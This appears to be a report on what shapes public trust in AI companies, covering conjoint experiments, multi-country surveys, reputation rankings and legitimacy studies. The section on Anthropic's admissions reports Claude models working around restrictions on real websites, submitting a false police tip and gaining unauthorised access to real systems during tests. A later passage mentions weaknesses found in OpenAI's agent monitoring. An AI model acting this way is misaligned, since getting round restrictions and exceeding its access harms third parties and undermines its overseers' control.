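| Attention to society | Neither foresees social benefits nor uses customers' feedback | Foresees benefits only: +0.689 | Foresees benefits and uses feedback: +1.524 |
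| Standards | Its own internal rules | National industry standards: +0.473 | International industry standards: +0.619 |
| Training data | A little, from public sources | A lot, from public sources: +0.430 | A little, designed for the task: +0.021 |
| Reliability | Works in standard situations | Also in some complex ones: +0.123 | Also in many complex ones: +0.140 |

The estimate for specially designed data, 0.021, is the only one indistinguishable from zero. The best possible company scored 4.53 points higher than the worst, and transparency and attention to society account for about three quarters of that difference.

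A company at the lowest level of every feature had an estimated grade of 2.865. To estimate the grade of any other company, one adds the effects of its better features. Take a company that explains its technology fully, foresees its benefits and listens to customers, but is at the lowest level on everything else:

2.865 + 1.817 + 1.524 = 6.206

Now take a company that explains nothing and ignores feedback, but whose technology copes with many complex situations:

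2.865 + 0.140 = 3.005

The open, responsive company scores about twice as high, a gap of 3.2 points. Prissé and colleagues do not state the maximum grade, so it is unclear how large this gap is relative to the full scale.

These sums treat the features as independent. Prissé and colleagues also estimated a model in which features could strengthen or weaken each other. In that model, full explanation and attention to society each added less on their own, but a company with both gained an extra 0.396 points. The open, responsive company scored 6.241, almost the same as before. The researchers suggest that people trust what a company says more when its conduct supports it.

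Partial openness had about half the effect of full openness. Its effect was roughly 0.2 points smaller if the company also trained on a lot of public data, and smaller by about the same amount if its technology handled some complex situations. The article's text describes the public-data interaction as positive, but its table gives it a minus sign. Prissé and colleagues think people may suspect that a company that explains only part of its technology is hiding the rest. The evidence for this is thin, because five features with three levels each produce 40 combinations like these, and about two would look significant by chance alone.

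In a second stage, participants chose which of two companies they trusted more. Both companies were average except for one strength each or one weakness each. Among companies with a strength, the one that offered full explanation won 72 percent of its pairings, followed by those with attention to society (65 percent), international standards (58 percent), reliability (38 percent) and specially designed data (17 percent). Among companies with a weakness, the one that explained nothing did worst, winning 37 percent of its pairings, and the one that followed only its own rules won 40 percent. Self-regulation seems to put people off more when it is a company's only visible fault than would be expected from the grades alone.

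Reliability had a small effect in the experiment, but even the least reliable company had technology that worked in standard situations. Participants didn't grade a company whose chatbot gets ordinary questions wrong, or whose agents break into other people's computers, so the small effect doesn't show that people don't care whether AI works. Prissé and colleagues think that participants assumed the technology would be good enough for their own limited use, which would make extra reliability worth little to them.

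The large effect of transparency also calls for caution. Participants read that a company gave full explanations but never saw one, so the researchers didn't test whether participants would understand or believe a real explanation. They also presented the company's openness as a fact, whereas a real company that calls itself open usually has critics who say it isn't. Prissé and colleagues suggest that participants valued explanations they might not understand because they expected other people in society to evaluate the technology for them. If so, an explanation helps mainly when somebody competent can check it.

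The participants, whose average age was 32, came from Telegram groups that recruit people in Singapore for experiments, and they took part in February 2024. Because this is a convenience sample, the exact effects may not hold for Singapore as a whole, let alone for the United States. People who read 40 lists in a row also notice differences that they would overlook in a news story. The companies had no names, so participants had no existing opinions of them.

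### What users bring with them

In Prissé and colleagues' experiment, participants' trust in a company depended partly on their existing attitudes to AI. Those who already trusted various uses of AI gave every company higher grades, by about 0.35 points for each extra point on a seven-point trust scale.

For *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,259 people in autumn 2024. All of them regularly used some kind of smart technology, such as ChatGPT, a smartwatch or a robot vacuum cleaner. They rated their trust in companies developing AI, such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, from 1 to 7. The average ranged from 2.97 in Ireland to 4.59 in Brazil, with the United States at 3.44. Only Brazil and South Africa were above the midpoint of 4. In all twelve countries, people trusted AI companies somewhat more than they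 trusted social media giants, although the survey gave Google as an example of both.

Cvetkovic and colleagues found that, in every country they studied, people who felt that new technology brought them closer to others who mattered to them tended to trust AI companies more. Holding the other predictors constant, a one standard deviation increase in this feeling was associated with an increase in trust of between 0.17 standard deviations (in Japan) and 0.40 (in Poland). A positive attitude to AI also predicted trust everywhere except Ireland.

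Cvetkovic and colleagues found that how capable users felt when using new technology did not predict their trust in AI companies in any of the twelve countries. The study did not measure how capable users thought the companies were, so this result does not support the finding that reliability had a small effect in Singapore.

This survey cannot show what causes trust, and people who already trust AI companies may be more willing to conduct their friendships through those companies' products. The survey did not vary any feature of a company, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the effect of transparency. It does suggest that a company's conduct is only one influence on trust, alongside the feelings people already have about technology. All the predictors together, including age, gender and economic status, explained only 11 percent of the differences in trust in Ireland and 37 percent in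 Brazil. The remaining differences may partly reflect companies' conduct, though some are surely noise from measuring trust with a single question.

### Whether a good record helps after bad news

*Effectiveness of value congruent disclosures and firm credibility in mitigating legitimacy threats* (O'Neill, Bondy and Hang, 2021) examines what happens when something has gone wrong at a company, which was not the case for any company in the Singapore experiment. The study used a story, based on a real local controversy, about an invented British firm that wanted to build a plant to dispose of waste by gasification.

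In a pretest, 162 students read either a neutral news story about the firm or a critical one that added the concerns of campaign groups. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the neutral story rated the firm's legitimacy at 4.96, and those who read the critical one rated it at 3.64. In the main study, another 231 students read the critical story and then the firm's reply. Each student saw the reply twice, once from a firm with a good environmental record that *The Times* had named among the 100 most socially conscious British companies, and once from a firm with a poor record and little expertise.

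The bad news lowered the firm's legitimacy by 1.32 points. The good record restored 0.82 of them, or about 62 percent, bringing legitimacy to 4.46. It offset a larger share of the rise in people's intention to act against the firm, for instance by signing a petition. That intention was 2.83 after neutral news, 3.67 after bad news and 2.87 after bad news about the firm with the good record, which is statistically the same as after neutral news. People can evidently think less of a firm without intending to protest against it.

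O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether a firm does better by appealing to its audience's values. Some replies promised to protect local people's health, some promised to protect nature, and some appealed to readers' own interests. Students who strongly held the value a reply appealed to did not rate the firm as more legitimate than students who held it weakly. Those who cared most about nature were more inclined to oppose the firm after reading the reply about nature. The researchers treat this as evidence against such messages, but they could not assign values at random, and people who love nature may well oppose a waste plant more strongly whatever the firm says.

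The experiment by O'Neill and colleagues compares a firm's own words with other people's account of its past. The students read about the firm's record in a news report that cited *The Times*, and never observed its conduct directly. The researchers' summary, that what firms do matters and what they say doesn't, is therefore a little too simple. The experiment does show that words alone did little, since firms with a bad record gave the same replies and averaged about 3.6 for legitimacy, roughly the level after the bad news alone.

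If the result carries over to AI companies, a developer with a good reputation for safety should survive one incident fairly well, but repeated incidents may be different. O'Neill and colleagues cite Shiu and Yang's finding that a good social and environmental record protected a firm's share price after a first bad event but not after later ones.

### METR's assessment and the missing evidence

Anthropic gave outsiders an unusual amount of access in 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It had access to data on training and computing power and to results from unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October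 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

METR had some independence from the company it was assessing. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies do give it access to their models and free use of them, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains. It also criticised Anthropic in the process. METR judged that the risk report Anthropic had published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey whose sample size and framing METR thought inadequate. (A conclusion can of course be true even if the argument for it is poor.)

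Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the November report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. According to Infobae, the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still assessing the pros and cons.

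The redactions matter more for some claims than for others. thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue that, apart from one jump, progress has not sped up. The case for acceleration depends on the scores of unreleased models, which only Anthropic can supply. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would slow progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. That view is even harder to check because, as thezvi notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

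The redactions give little reason to think that the main finding is false. The finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown, though it may have appealed to potential investors, and McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own. But the redactions prevent other experts from checking for mistakes that METR and Anthropic might both have made. If Prissé and colleagues are right that people value explanations because they expect somebody competent to evaluate them, Anthropic only partly met that expectation. In their experiment, selective explanations produced about half as much trust as full ones. However, participants were given no reason for the selectiveness, and it is unknown whether one like McCandlish's would have changed their minds.

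Anthropic also has some say over who examines it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A company that picks its examiners can still receive an honest report, as METR's criticisms show, but outsiders will reasonably wonder what the examiners it didn't pick would have found.

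### Anthropic's admissions of failure

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

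The most criticized case happened in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders, as Fortune reported. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

An admission like this can make people think a company is more honest but less capable. O'Neill and colleagues cite research in which people found bad news from a firm more credible than good news, because managers have little reason to invent it. But the admission also shows that Anthropic could not keep its model off a police website. The two-month delay can count against both Anthropic's ability and its honesty. Its monitoring was poor if it needed most of that time to notice what the model had done, but it lacked integrity if it noticed early and waited to tell the police. An outsider would need to know when Anthropic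 found the tip to tell which happened.

It was also the third such disclosure since the summer. In July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company said that models including Mythos 5 had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A fuller account followed in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same partner had built the evaluations behind all four incidents in that account, that Anthropic had wrongly told the models they were in a simulation, and that the company notified everyone affected.

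The October incidents are harder to attribute to one misconfigured set of tests than the earlier ones, since some of the actions happened during Anthropic's internal use of Claude and most involved a model getting around a restriction. Each disclosure is evidence that Anthropic looks for failures and reports them, but together the disclosures also form a record of failures. Based on Shiu and Yang's finding, the company should expect its good reputation to protect it less with each incident.

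### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On the same day, 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

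The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right, because they cannot see the messages in question. OpenAI has an ordinary interest in controlling what information leaves the company, even when it goes to a respected evaluator. METR's *Updates* report that METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026, although it believes nobody gained access to sensitive information. The same page also contains evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to shut METR out. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees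 and a colleague from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Most or all of that work may have taken place before the dismissals, so it is weaker evidence of how OpenAI treated METR afterwards.

The dispute could damage OpenAI's credibility even if its account is accurate. The public learns about conditions inside AI companies largely from employees and the few outsiders the companies let in. If employees think they may lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, the public can no longer treat their silence as evidence that all is well. OpenAI could reduce the damage without revealing the sensitive information by publishing the rules it says the three broke, or by letting someone independent review the investigation.

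### Whether disclosure has raised trust in a real developer

Most large companies disclose little about AI. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* compares public concerns with what 1,002 of the largest US-based companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had published on nine AI topics by August 2026. The topics ranged from preventing harm to AI's effect on jobs. Nearly half the companies (498) had published nothing on any of them. Only 10 percent had published a policy on preventing harm, deception or manipulation, and 14 percent had one on keeping humans in charge. Only Salesforce covered all nine topics, so OpenAI and Anthropic each missed at least one. Most of the companies use AI but don't develop it, so the totals are a poor guide to frontier developers.

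Just Capital also surveyed 1,000 American adults, and 55 percent of them, including 72 percent of daily AI users, said they would trust AI models more if developers slowed down so that each release could be evaluated more carefully. Just Capital presents its research as help for companies that want to earn trust. But the respondents were predicting how they would react to a hypothetical slowdown, and the question did not cover disclosure or trust in companies. They also came from a nonrandom online sample.

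There is still no good evidence that disclosure has raised trust in a real frontier AI developer. The polls can't provide it because too much happens at once. If trust in AI companies had changed in mid-October, nobody could have said whether Anthropic's disclosure or OpenAI's dismissals had caused the change. An experiment could test this better by showing one group a summary of METR's findings, a second group the same summary with a note about the redactions, and a third group neither, then asking everyone how much they believe what Anthropic says about its models.

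Such an experiment would also have to measure approval separately from belief, because people could believe a company's explanation and still hold what it reveals against the company. The imaginary companies in Singapore could explain everything about their technology and admit nothing worse than a narrow range of uses. A real developer's full explanation would include break-ins, a false tip to the police and research that is speeding up while its chief executive calls for a slowdown.

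## Why some AI companies are judged better than others

People tend to judge "AI companies" more harshly than the AI brands they know. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents surveys by the research firm Morning Consult that measure net trust, the percentage of people who trust a company or brand minus the percentage who don't. American adults' net trust in AI companies as a group to use AI responsibly was −14 points. Net trust in single brands to do the right thing was +23 points for Google's Gemini and +18 for ChatGPT.

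The same thing happens in Britain. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59 percent of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 52 percent for arms manufacturers. Yet ChatGPT's net trust in Britain was +11 in Morning Consult's surveys. The questions differ, so naming a brand may not account for the whole gap. But people asked about "AI companies" probably think of an industry and what it may do to their jobs, while many of those asked about ChatGPT think of a tool that has helped them with tasks such as writing a letter.

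### Who has heard of them

In March 2026, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey of the California Institute of Technology asked 2,187 registered voters which companies on a list they had heard of (*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, 2026). They included a made-up company, Moros, to catch people who tick boxes carelessly. Only 1.8 percent said they had heard of it, so false claims can't account for much of the other results.

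Almost everyone had heard of Google and Amazon, at 96 percent each, while 74 percent had heard of OpenAI, 54 percent of the chip maker Nvidia, 47 percent of Anthropic, 42 percent of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and 15 percent of Elon Musk's xAI. The people who had heard of Anthropic were also an unusual group, because Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to know of it, men about 12 points more likely than women, and people with a postgraduate degree 26 points more likely than people with no more than a high school education.

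Products are often more familiar than their makers. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 51 percent of 1,690 adults had heard of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Verasight listed Grok with Musk's name beside it, which may have helped, but neither that nor the difference in samples easily explains the gap between Grok's 51 percent and xAI's 15 percent. A product can also be more popular than the company that makes it. ChatGPT's net trust in the United States is +18, twice OpenAI's.

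Many people who have heard of a company still have no opinion of it. In Morning Consult's surveys of March and April 2026, 73 percent of adults had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, compared with 80 percent for xAI and 44 percent for OpenAI. Laughlin concludes that opinions of these companies have not hardened. With so many people undecided, a company's rating can also depend heavily on how a pollster treats people who don't know it.

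### Anthropic's good reputation and poor ratings

The May 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks prominent companies in America by reputation each year, placed Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th, Axios reported. That month the polling firm co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters about eight technology companies. According to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively, by 20 points on average, but viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI negatively, by 20 to 42 points. Asked which of the eight they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59 percent chose none or were unsure.

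The 59 percent conflicts with the ranking less than it seems. Voters could name only one company, so someone who thought well of both Google and Anthropic had to leave one out. Google came first with just 10 percent. The 59 percent also combines voters who distrust all eight companies with voters who don't know.

The negative ratings are harder to reconcile with 15th place. Harris's procedure, which Axios (2026) and The Harris Poll (2026) describe, explains part of the conflict. In December 2025, 6,226 people named the companies they thought had the best and worst reputations, and Harris took the 100 named most often. Between 13 February and 3 March, another 18,523 people said which of the 100 they were familiar with and rated two or three of those (the two accounts differ on how many). People who had never heard of Anthropic therefore had no influence on its rank. About 325 people rated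 each company.

The score also measures more than approval. Besides trust and character, it covers business trajectory, which favours fast-growing companies. Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry, came fourth in The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026). A rank only compares companies with each other, and some of the 100 made the list because people named them as the worst.

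*America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026), by the American advocacy group Climate Power, contains another set of ratings, which Blue Rose Research collected online. The table shows the two companies' ratings in all four polls. Figures with a plus or minus sign are positive answers minus negative answers.

| Poll | Whose answers count | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose for Climate Power, December 2025 | 4,655 people | −5 (79% gave neither answer) | −7 (35% gave neither) |
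| Harris for Axios, February–March 2026 | About 325 people familiar with each company | 15th of 100 | 68th of 100 |
| Morning Consult, in Laughlin, March–April 2026 | All adults | +8 (73% had no opinion) | +9 (44% had no opinion) |
| co/efficient for Veleonis, May 2026 | 1,566 registered voters | Between −20 and −42 | Between −20 and −42 |

The co/efficient result for Anthropic, a net rating of −20, is an outlier. In Morning Consult's surveys, only about 26 percent of adults had an opinion of the company. If a similar share of voters had one in the co/efficient poll, and the poll counted every voter and let people say they had no opinion, a rating of −20 would require 23 percent to dislike Anthropic and 3 percent to like it. That is hard to believe, since Morning Consult found that 17 percent trusted the company and 9 percent didn't.

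co/efficient may have counted only voters who had an opinion, in which case −20 means 60 percent against and 40 percent for. Or voters who didn't know Anthropic may have rated it anyway, based on their view of AI. Something similar seems to have happened in the Blue Rose survey, where 44 percent of people gave an opinion of xAI, although only 15 percent of the Caltech sample had heard of it. Many of those who gave an opinion were probably rating Musk or his social network, X.

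The samples may also differ. In co/efficient's poll, which reached voters by text message and landline, 68 percent were more concerned than excited about AI. The Pew Research Center's figure was 52 percent, according to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust, its makers even less trusted* (2026). But another 37 percent of Pew's respondents were equally concerned and excited. If co/efficient didn't offer that answer, that alone could explain the difference.

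Harris's rule about familiarity probably explains the largest part of the conflict. Such a rule can change the result within a single poll. In Morning Consult's, Anthropic and OpenAI are practically level among all adults, but among people with an opinion, 65 percent trust Anthropic and 58 percent trust OpenAI. The rule can't explain everything, though, since even a 60 to 40 split against Anthropic would be far from Morning Consult's result. In the Blue Rose survey, Anthropic did worse than OpenAI among people with an opinion (38 percent positive against 45 percent), so its advantage among those who know it may be recent or may depend on the question.

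### What older products contribute

Voters polled by co/efficient liked the four companies that became known for shopping, devices, search and office software, and disliked the four known for AI, social media or both. Morning Consult's ratings of AI brands follow a similar pattern. Gemini (+23) and Microsoft Copilot (+21) rate highest, Meta AI has +8, and xAI comes last.

One explanation is that people transfer their opinion of a company's older products to its AI. In *Legitimacy by association?*, Sievert, Pinz and Helmig (2025) studied a related effect they call horizontal spillover, in which a judgement of one organisation affects the judgement of another connected to it. They ran two experiments in Germany about a public authority that was modernising a prison.

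In the first experiment, 1,000 adults read descriptions of the authority and a private firm and rated the legitimacy of each. After about five minutes on another task, they read about the modernisation project. The researchers randomly varied whether the authority worked alone or with the firm, and whether the project succeeded, failed or had no stated outcome. Participants then rated the organisations again.

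The firm's involvement by itself made little difference to ratings of the authority. But among the 498 people who read about a partnership, those whose opinion of the firm had improved also tended to rate the authority slightly higher. Their earlier opinion of the authority mattered much more. Each extra point in the first rating went with about half a point more in the second. A better opinion of the firm may have spilled over to the authority, but something else in the story could also have improved opinions of both.

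The second experiment, with 1,510 adults, was meant to settle this. Everyone read about a partnership, and the researchers varied the firm's standing. Some participants read that it had certificates and general approval, others that it lacked them, and a control group read a neutral description. A better description raised ratings of the firm. To estimate the spillover, Sievert and colleagues multiplied that effect by the link between ratings of the firm and ratings of the authority, the same *a* × *b* calculation as in research on attributed motives:

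| Ground for legitimacy | Effect on the firm (*a*) | Link to the authority (*b*) | Spillover (*a* × *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.069 |
| Morality | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.094 |
| Being taken for granted | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.036 |

(The article prints 0.0696 for the second product, evidently a slip.)

The evidence is weaker than Sievert and colleagues claim. They randomised the description of the firm, but it had no detectable overall effect on how participants' ratings of the authority changed. The estimates were 0.01 or 0.02, with a standard error of 0.03. The case for a spillover therefore depends on *b*, which the researchers did not randomise. The results are compatible with a small spillover but give little support for a large one.

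Applying this to AI companies requires a further inference, because Google and Gemini are not separate partners in a project. They are more closely connected, so the spillover could well be stronger. Some survey evidence suggests this. Meta AI is the only brand on which a majority of people who don't use AI have an opinion, though they can hardly be judging it from experience. Laughlin attributes this to the prominence of Facebook and Meta. In Japan, Google Search is the most trusted brand Morning Consult tracks, and Laughlin thinks this gives Gemini an advantage.

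But a famous name doesn't guarantee trust in AI. Gemini used to be well behind ChatGPT in Japan and has only recently drawn level, although Google was already a household name. In the United States its net trust rose by six points in a year, and a reputation that Google has had for decades can't easily explain such a recent rise. People also distinguish between tasks. In co/efficient's poll, 54 percent of voters chose Google as the company they trusted most for online search, but only 10 percent chose it for developing AI responsibly. (Whether a company seems the right kind of organisation for a task is a separate influence on its legitimacy.)

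### The people in charge

AI companies have unusually visible leaders, and people could judge a company by what they think of its leader. Pollsters often ask about these leaders as a group, as YouGov did in November 2026 in *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*. Quinnipiac University had found in September that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

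The CNBC poll of young Americans asked about nine people. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 in August 2026, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Distrust ranged from 65 percent for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81 percent for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*.

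Veleonis also gives net ratings from co/efficient's poll for four of the nine leaders. The table shows the share of young adults who trusted each leader minus the share who didn't, and each leader's net rating among registered voters.

| Leader | Company | Adults aged 18–34, August | Registered voters, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | −30 | −3 |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | −38 | −51 |
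| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | −42 | −66 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | −52 | −33 |

Amodei did much better than Altman among voters and much worse among young adults. Age and the form of the question may both be part of the reason. TechSpot reports that 31 percent of respondents in the CNBC poll trust Altman, and Wilkins reports that 69 percent distrust him. The shares for and against each leader add up to 100 percent, so the results include no "don't know" answers, although many respondents surely didn't know some of the names. Even Altman is familiar to only 46 percent of Americans in YouGov's ratings. If someone has to say whether they trust a stranger with a dangerous technology, "no" is the sensible answer, and this lowers the less famous leader's trust rating more.

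Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, since Nadella isn't especially famous and still did best of these four in both polls. Microsoft's good reputation may carry over to him.

Morning Consult's results suggest that firm distrust of the leaders is less common than the CNBC poll implies. Its respondents chose from a list of statements about American AI companies. Only 28 percent agreed that untrustworthy people ran the companies, though just 12 percent agreed that the leaders were generally credible and trustworthy. At least 60 percent chose neither statement.

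It is unclear how much an unpopular leader harms a company. In co/efficient's poll, Altman's rating was at least 9 points below OpenAI's, and Zuckerberg's was at least 24 points below Meta's. Voters evidently distinguish between a company and its leader. Polls can't show whether the companies would have been rated higher under someone else, but an experiment could, by describing the same company with different people in charge.

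### Republicans and Democrats

OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios reports that Anthropic's scores among Republicans and Democrats were 1 point apart in 2026.

The 11-point change that Axios reports in the gap between the parties' ratings of OpenAI is probably real. With about 325 raters per company, each party might supply 110. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points (an assumption), the margin of error for the gap in one poll is 1.96 × 20 × √(1/110 + 1/110), or about 5 points. For the change between two such polls, it is about 7.5 points, less than the reported 11. Axios (2024) also describes ratings on nine dimensions, and Harris has since dropped some, including innovation, and added relevance. These revisions moved overall scores by only 0.1 points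 on average, but they could have had a larger effect on differences between the parties.

Axios suggests that President Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have reassured Republicans. If so, they are responding to what legitimacy researchers call authorization. Democrats' growing doubts seem to matter at least as much, because Morning Consult found that the average net trust of ten AI brands fell among Democrats after October 2025 and held steady among Republicans. Independents had lower net trust than either party in March and April 2026, at +5.9, compared with +10.9 for Democrats and +18.8 for Republicans.

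Anthropic had quarrelled with the Trump administration early in the year, when it refused to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Republicans simply followed the White House, they should have rated Anthropic lower than Democrats did. They may instead have liked AI companies in general but disapproved of Anthropic, with the two effects cancelling out. This is conjecture, and some people gave their ratings as early as 13 February, when they may not have heard of the quarrel.

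The small gap may also depend on who knew the company. Republicans were 20 points less likely than Democrats to have heard of Anthropic, and Harris counted only people who said they were familiar with it. The Republicans who rated it could therefore be more interested in technology than most of their party. John Gerzema, Harris's chief executive, said all the AI firms except Anthropic had shifted to the right. But the poll cannot show whether opinion of Anthropic has shifted, because the company was first included in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026).

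In Britain, opinions of AI companies differ little by political party but a lot by how often people use AI, according to TechRadar. Among people who use AI every day, 41 percent viewed the companies favourably and 34 percent unfavourably, while 76 percent of those who don't use it viewed them unfavourably. As with worries about job losses, using AI may change people's opinions, or their opinions may affect whether they use it.

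### Differences between countries

Morning Consult measures trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries, so opinions of the same product can be compared across countries. In every country, more people trusted it than distrusted it. Net trust ranged from +80 in Nigeria to +3 in Canada, and the United States ranked 22nd. The table shows some of the countries for which Laughlin also reports the change over a year.

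| Country | Net trust in ChatGPT, 2026 | Change since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 72.5 | +9.9 |
| Brazil | 55.5 | +8.2 |
| South Korea | 47.1 | +4.9 |
| Germany | 21.8 | +4.5 |
| United States | 18.0 | −1.4 |
| United Kingdom | 11.2 | +4.6 |
| Sweden | 10.5 | +4.6 |
| Australia | 6.7 | −6.5 |
| Canada | 3.0 | −3.1 |

Distrust extends beyond the English-speaking developed world, where Laughlin writes that it is almost entirely concentrated. Sweden and the Netherlands are at about 10 and Russia at about 13, all lower than the United States. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia do have a low average, 9.7, which is about 30 points below the other 24 countries. But they stand out more for the direction of change, since the only three declines Laughlin reports were in this group, in every country except the United Kingdom.

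The English language is unlikely to be the cause, because trust is high in Nigeria and India. Wealth fits better, but not perfectly, because Saudi Arabia (+55) and South Korea are rich and trusting. Some of the difference may come from the surveys. People in some countries are more willing to give pollsters favourable answers, and online samples in poorer countries tend to include too many educated city dwellers, a group that trusts AI brands more than average in the United States. These problems could exaggerate the gap between India and Canada, but they would explain little of the gap between Spain (+36) and the Netherlands (+10).

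The twelve-country survey by Cvetkovic and colleagues also found much more trust in Brazil than in the United States. Trust was lowest in Ireland, a rich, English-speaking country that is not on Morning Consult's list.

National averages also hide differences by age. Morning Consult has figures for people aged 65 and over in 26 of the 28 countries, and in 23 of those this group trusted ChatGPT less than any younger group did. In Britain, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada, more of them distrusted it than trusted it. In the United States, net trust was nearly as low among adults under 30 (+12.9) as among those 65 and over (+10.3), but in Britain the two groups were 21 points apart. The young Americans in the CNBC poll are therefore a poor guide to what young people elsewhere think of AI companies.

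## How private opinions differ from the collective verdict

Polls record what people tell a stranger in confidence. When the same people decide whether to criticise an AI company at work or sign a petition, they also consider what the people around them seem to accept, and they can misjudge this. If enough of them are wrong in the same direction, a company can keep its public legitimacy when few people privately consider it legitimate, or lose it when most do.

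### How judgements become public

Bitektine and Haack argue that people often suppress judgements that go against the apparent consensus. A verdict can therefore look settled while many of the people who uphold it privately reject it. Suppose a schoolteacher thinks that OpenAI has no place in education but believes that other people approve of it. In Bitektine and Haack's account, she can speak up, go along or keep quiet at the next staff meeting, and her colleagues will take whatever she does as evidence. If she says nothing, they see one more person with no apparent objection, which makes it a little harder for the next person to object.

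In *Legitimacy Revisited*, Haack, Schilke and Zucker (2021) separate validity from consensus, the extent to which people's own judgements agree. Two schools might both use ChatGPT without complaint. In the first, nearly all the teachers think this is right. In the second, half think it is wrong, but each of them believes that hardly anyone else does. A visitor would notice no difference, but one teacher who objected openly would change little in the first school and perhaps a great deal in the second.

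It is hard to study when people voice their private judgments, because those who stay silent leave no record. *When Do Evaluators Publicly Express Their Legitimacy Judgments?* (van den Broek et al., 2022) uses three vignette experiments and a field study to examine the role of peer endorsement and of whether people judge in a passive or evaluative mode. Experiments control what people see but usually record only what they say they would do, so the field study complements them by observing real behaviour, though with much less control.

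Peers can affect both how people judge an organisation and whether they voice that judgement. According to Thaler and colleagues, van den Broek's team found that endorsement by peers on social media affects what people think of an organisation, though the team did not test the effect of authorities at the same time. A count of posts cannot show whether someone who attacks an AI company after reading many similar posts has changed their mind, or has disliked the company for years and only now feels safe to say so.

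### Experts, fellow citizens and the right kind of organisation

Thaler and colleagues tested how much these outside opinions matter when people receive several at once. In their first experiment, 663 German adults each read one of eight versions of an invented newspaper article about a city's public participation process. The versions differed in whether the organisation in charge was the city administration or a private company, whether an independent network of experts approved of it or criticised it (the authorization cue), and whether citizens thought it appropriate (the endorsement cue). Participants rated how proper the organisation was, from 1 to 7.

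The table gives the ratings that follow from the researchers' estimates.

| Experts | Citizens | City administration | Private company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Approve | Disapprove | 5.26 | 5.03 |
| Criticise | Approve | 5.01 | 4.78 |
| Criticise | Disapprove | 4.77 | 4.54 |

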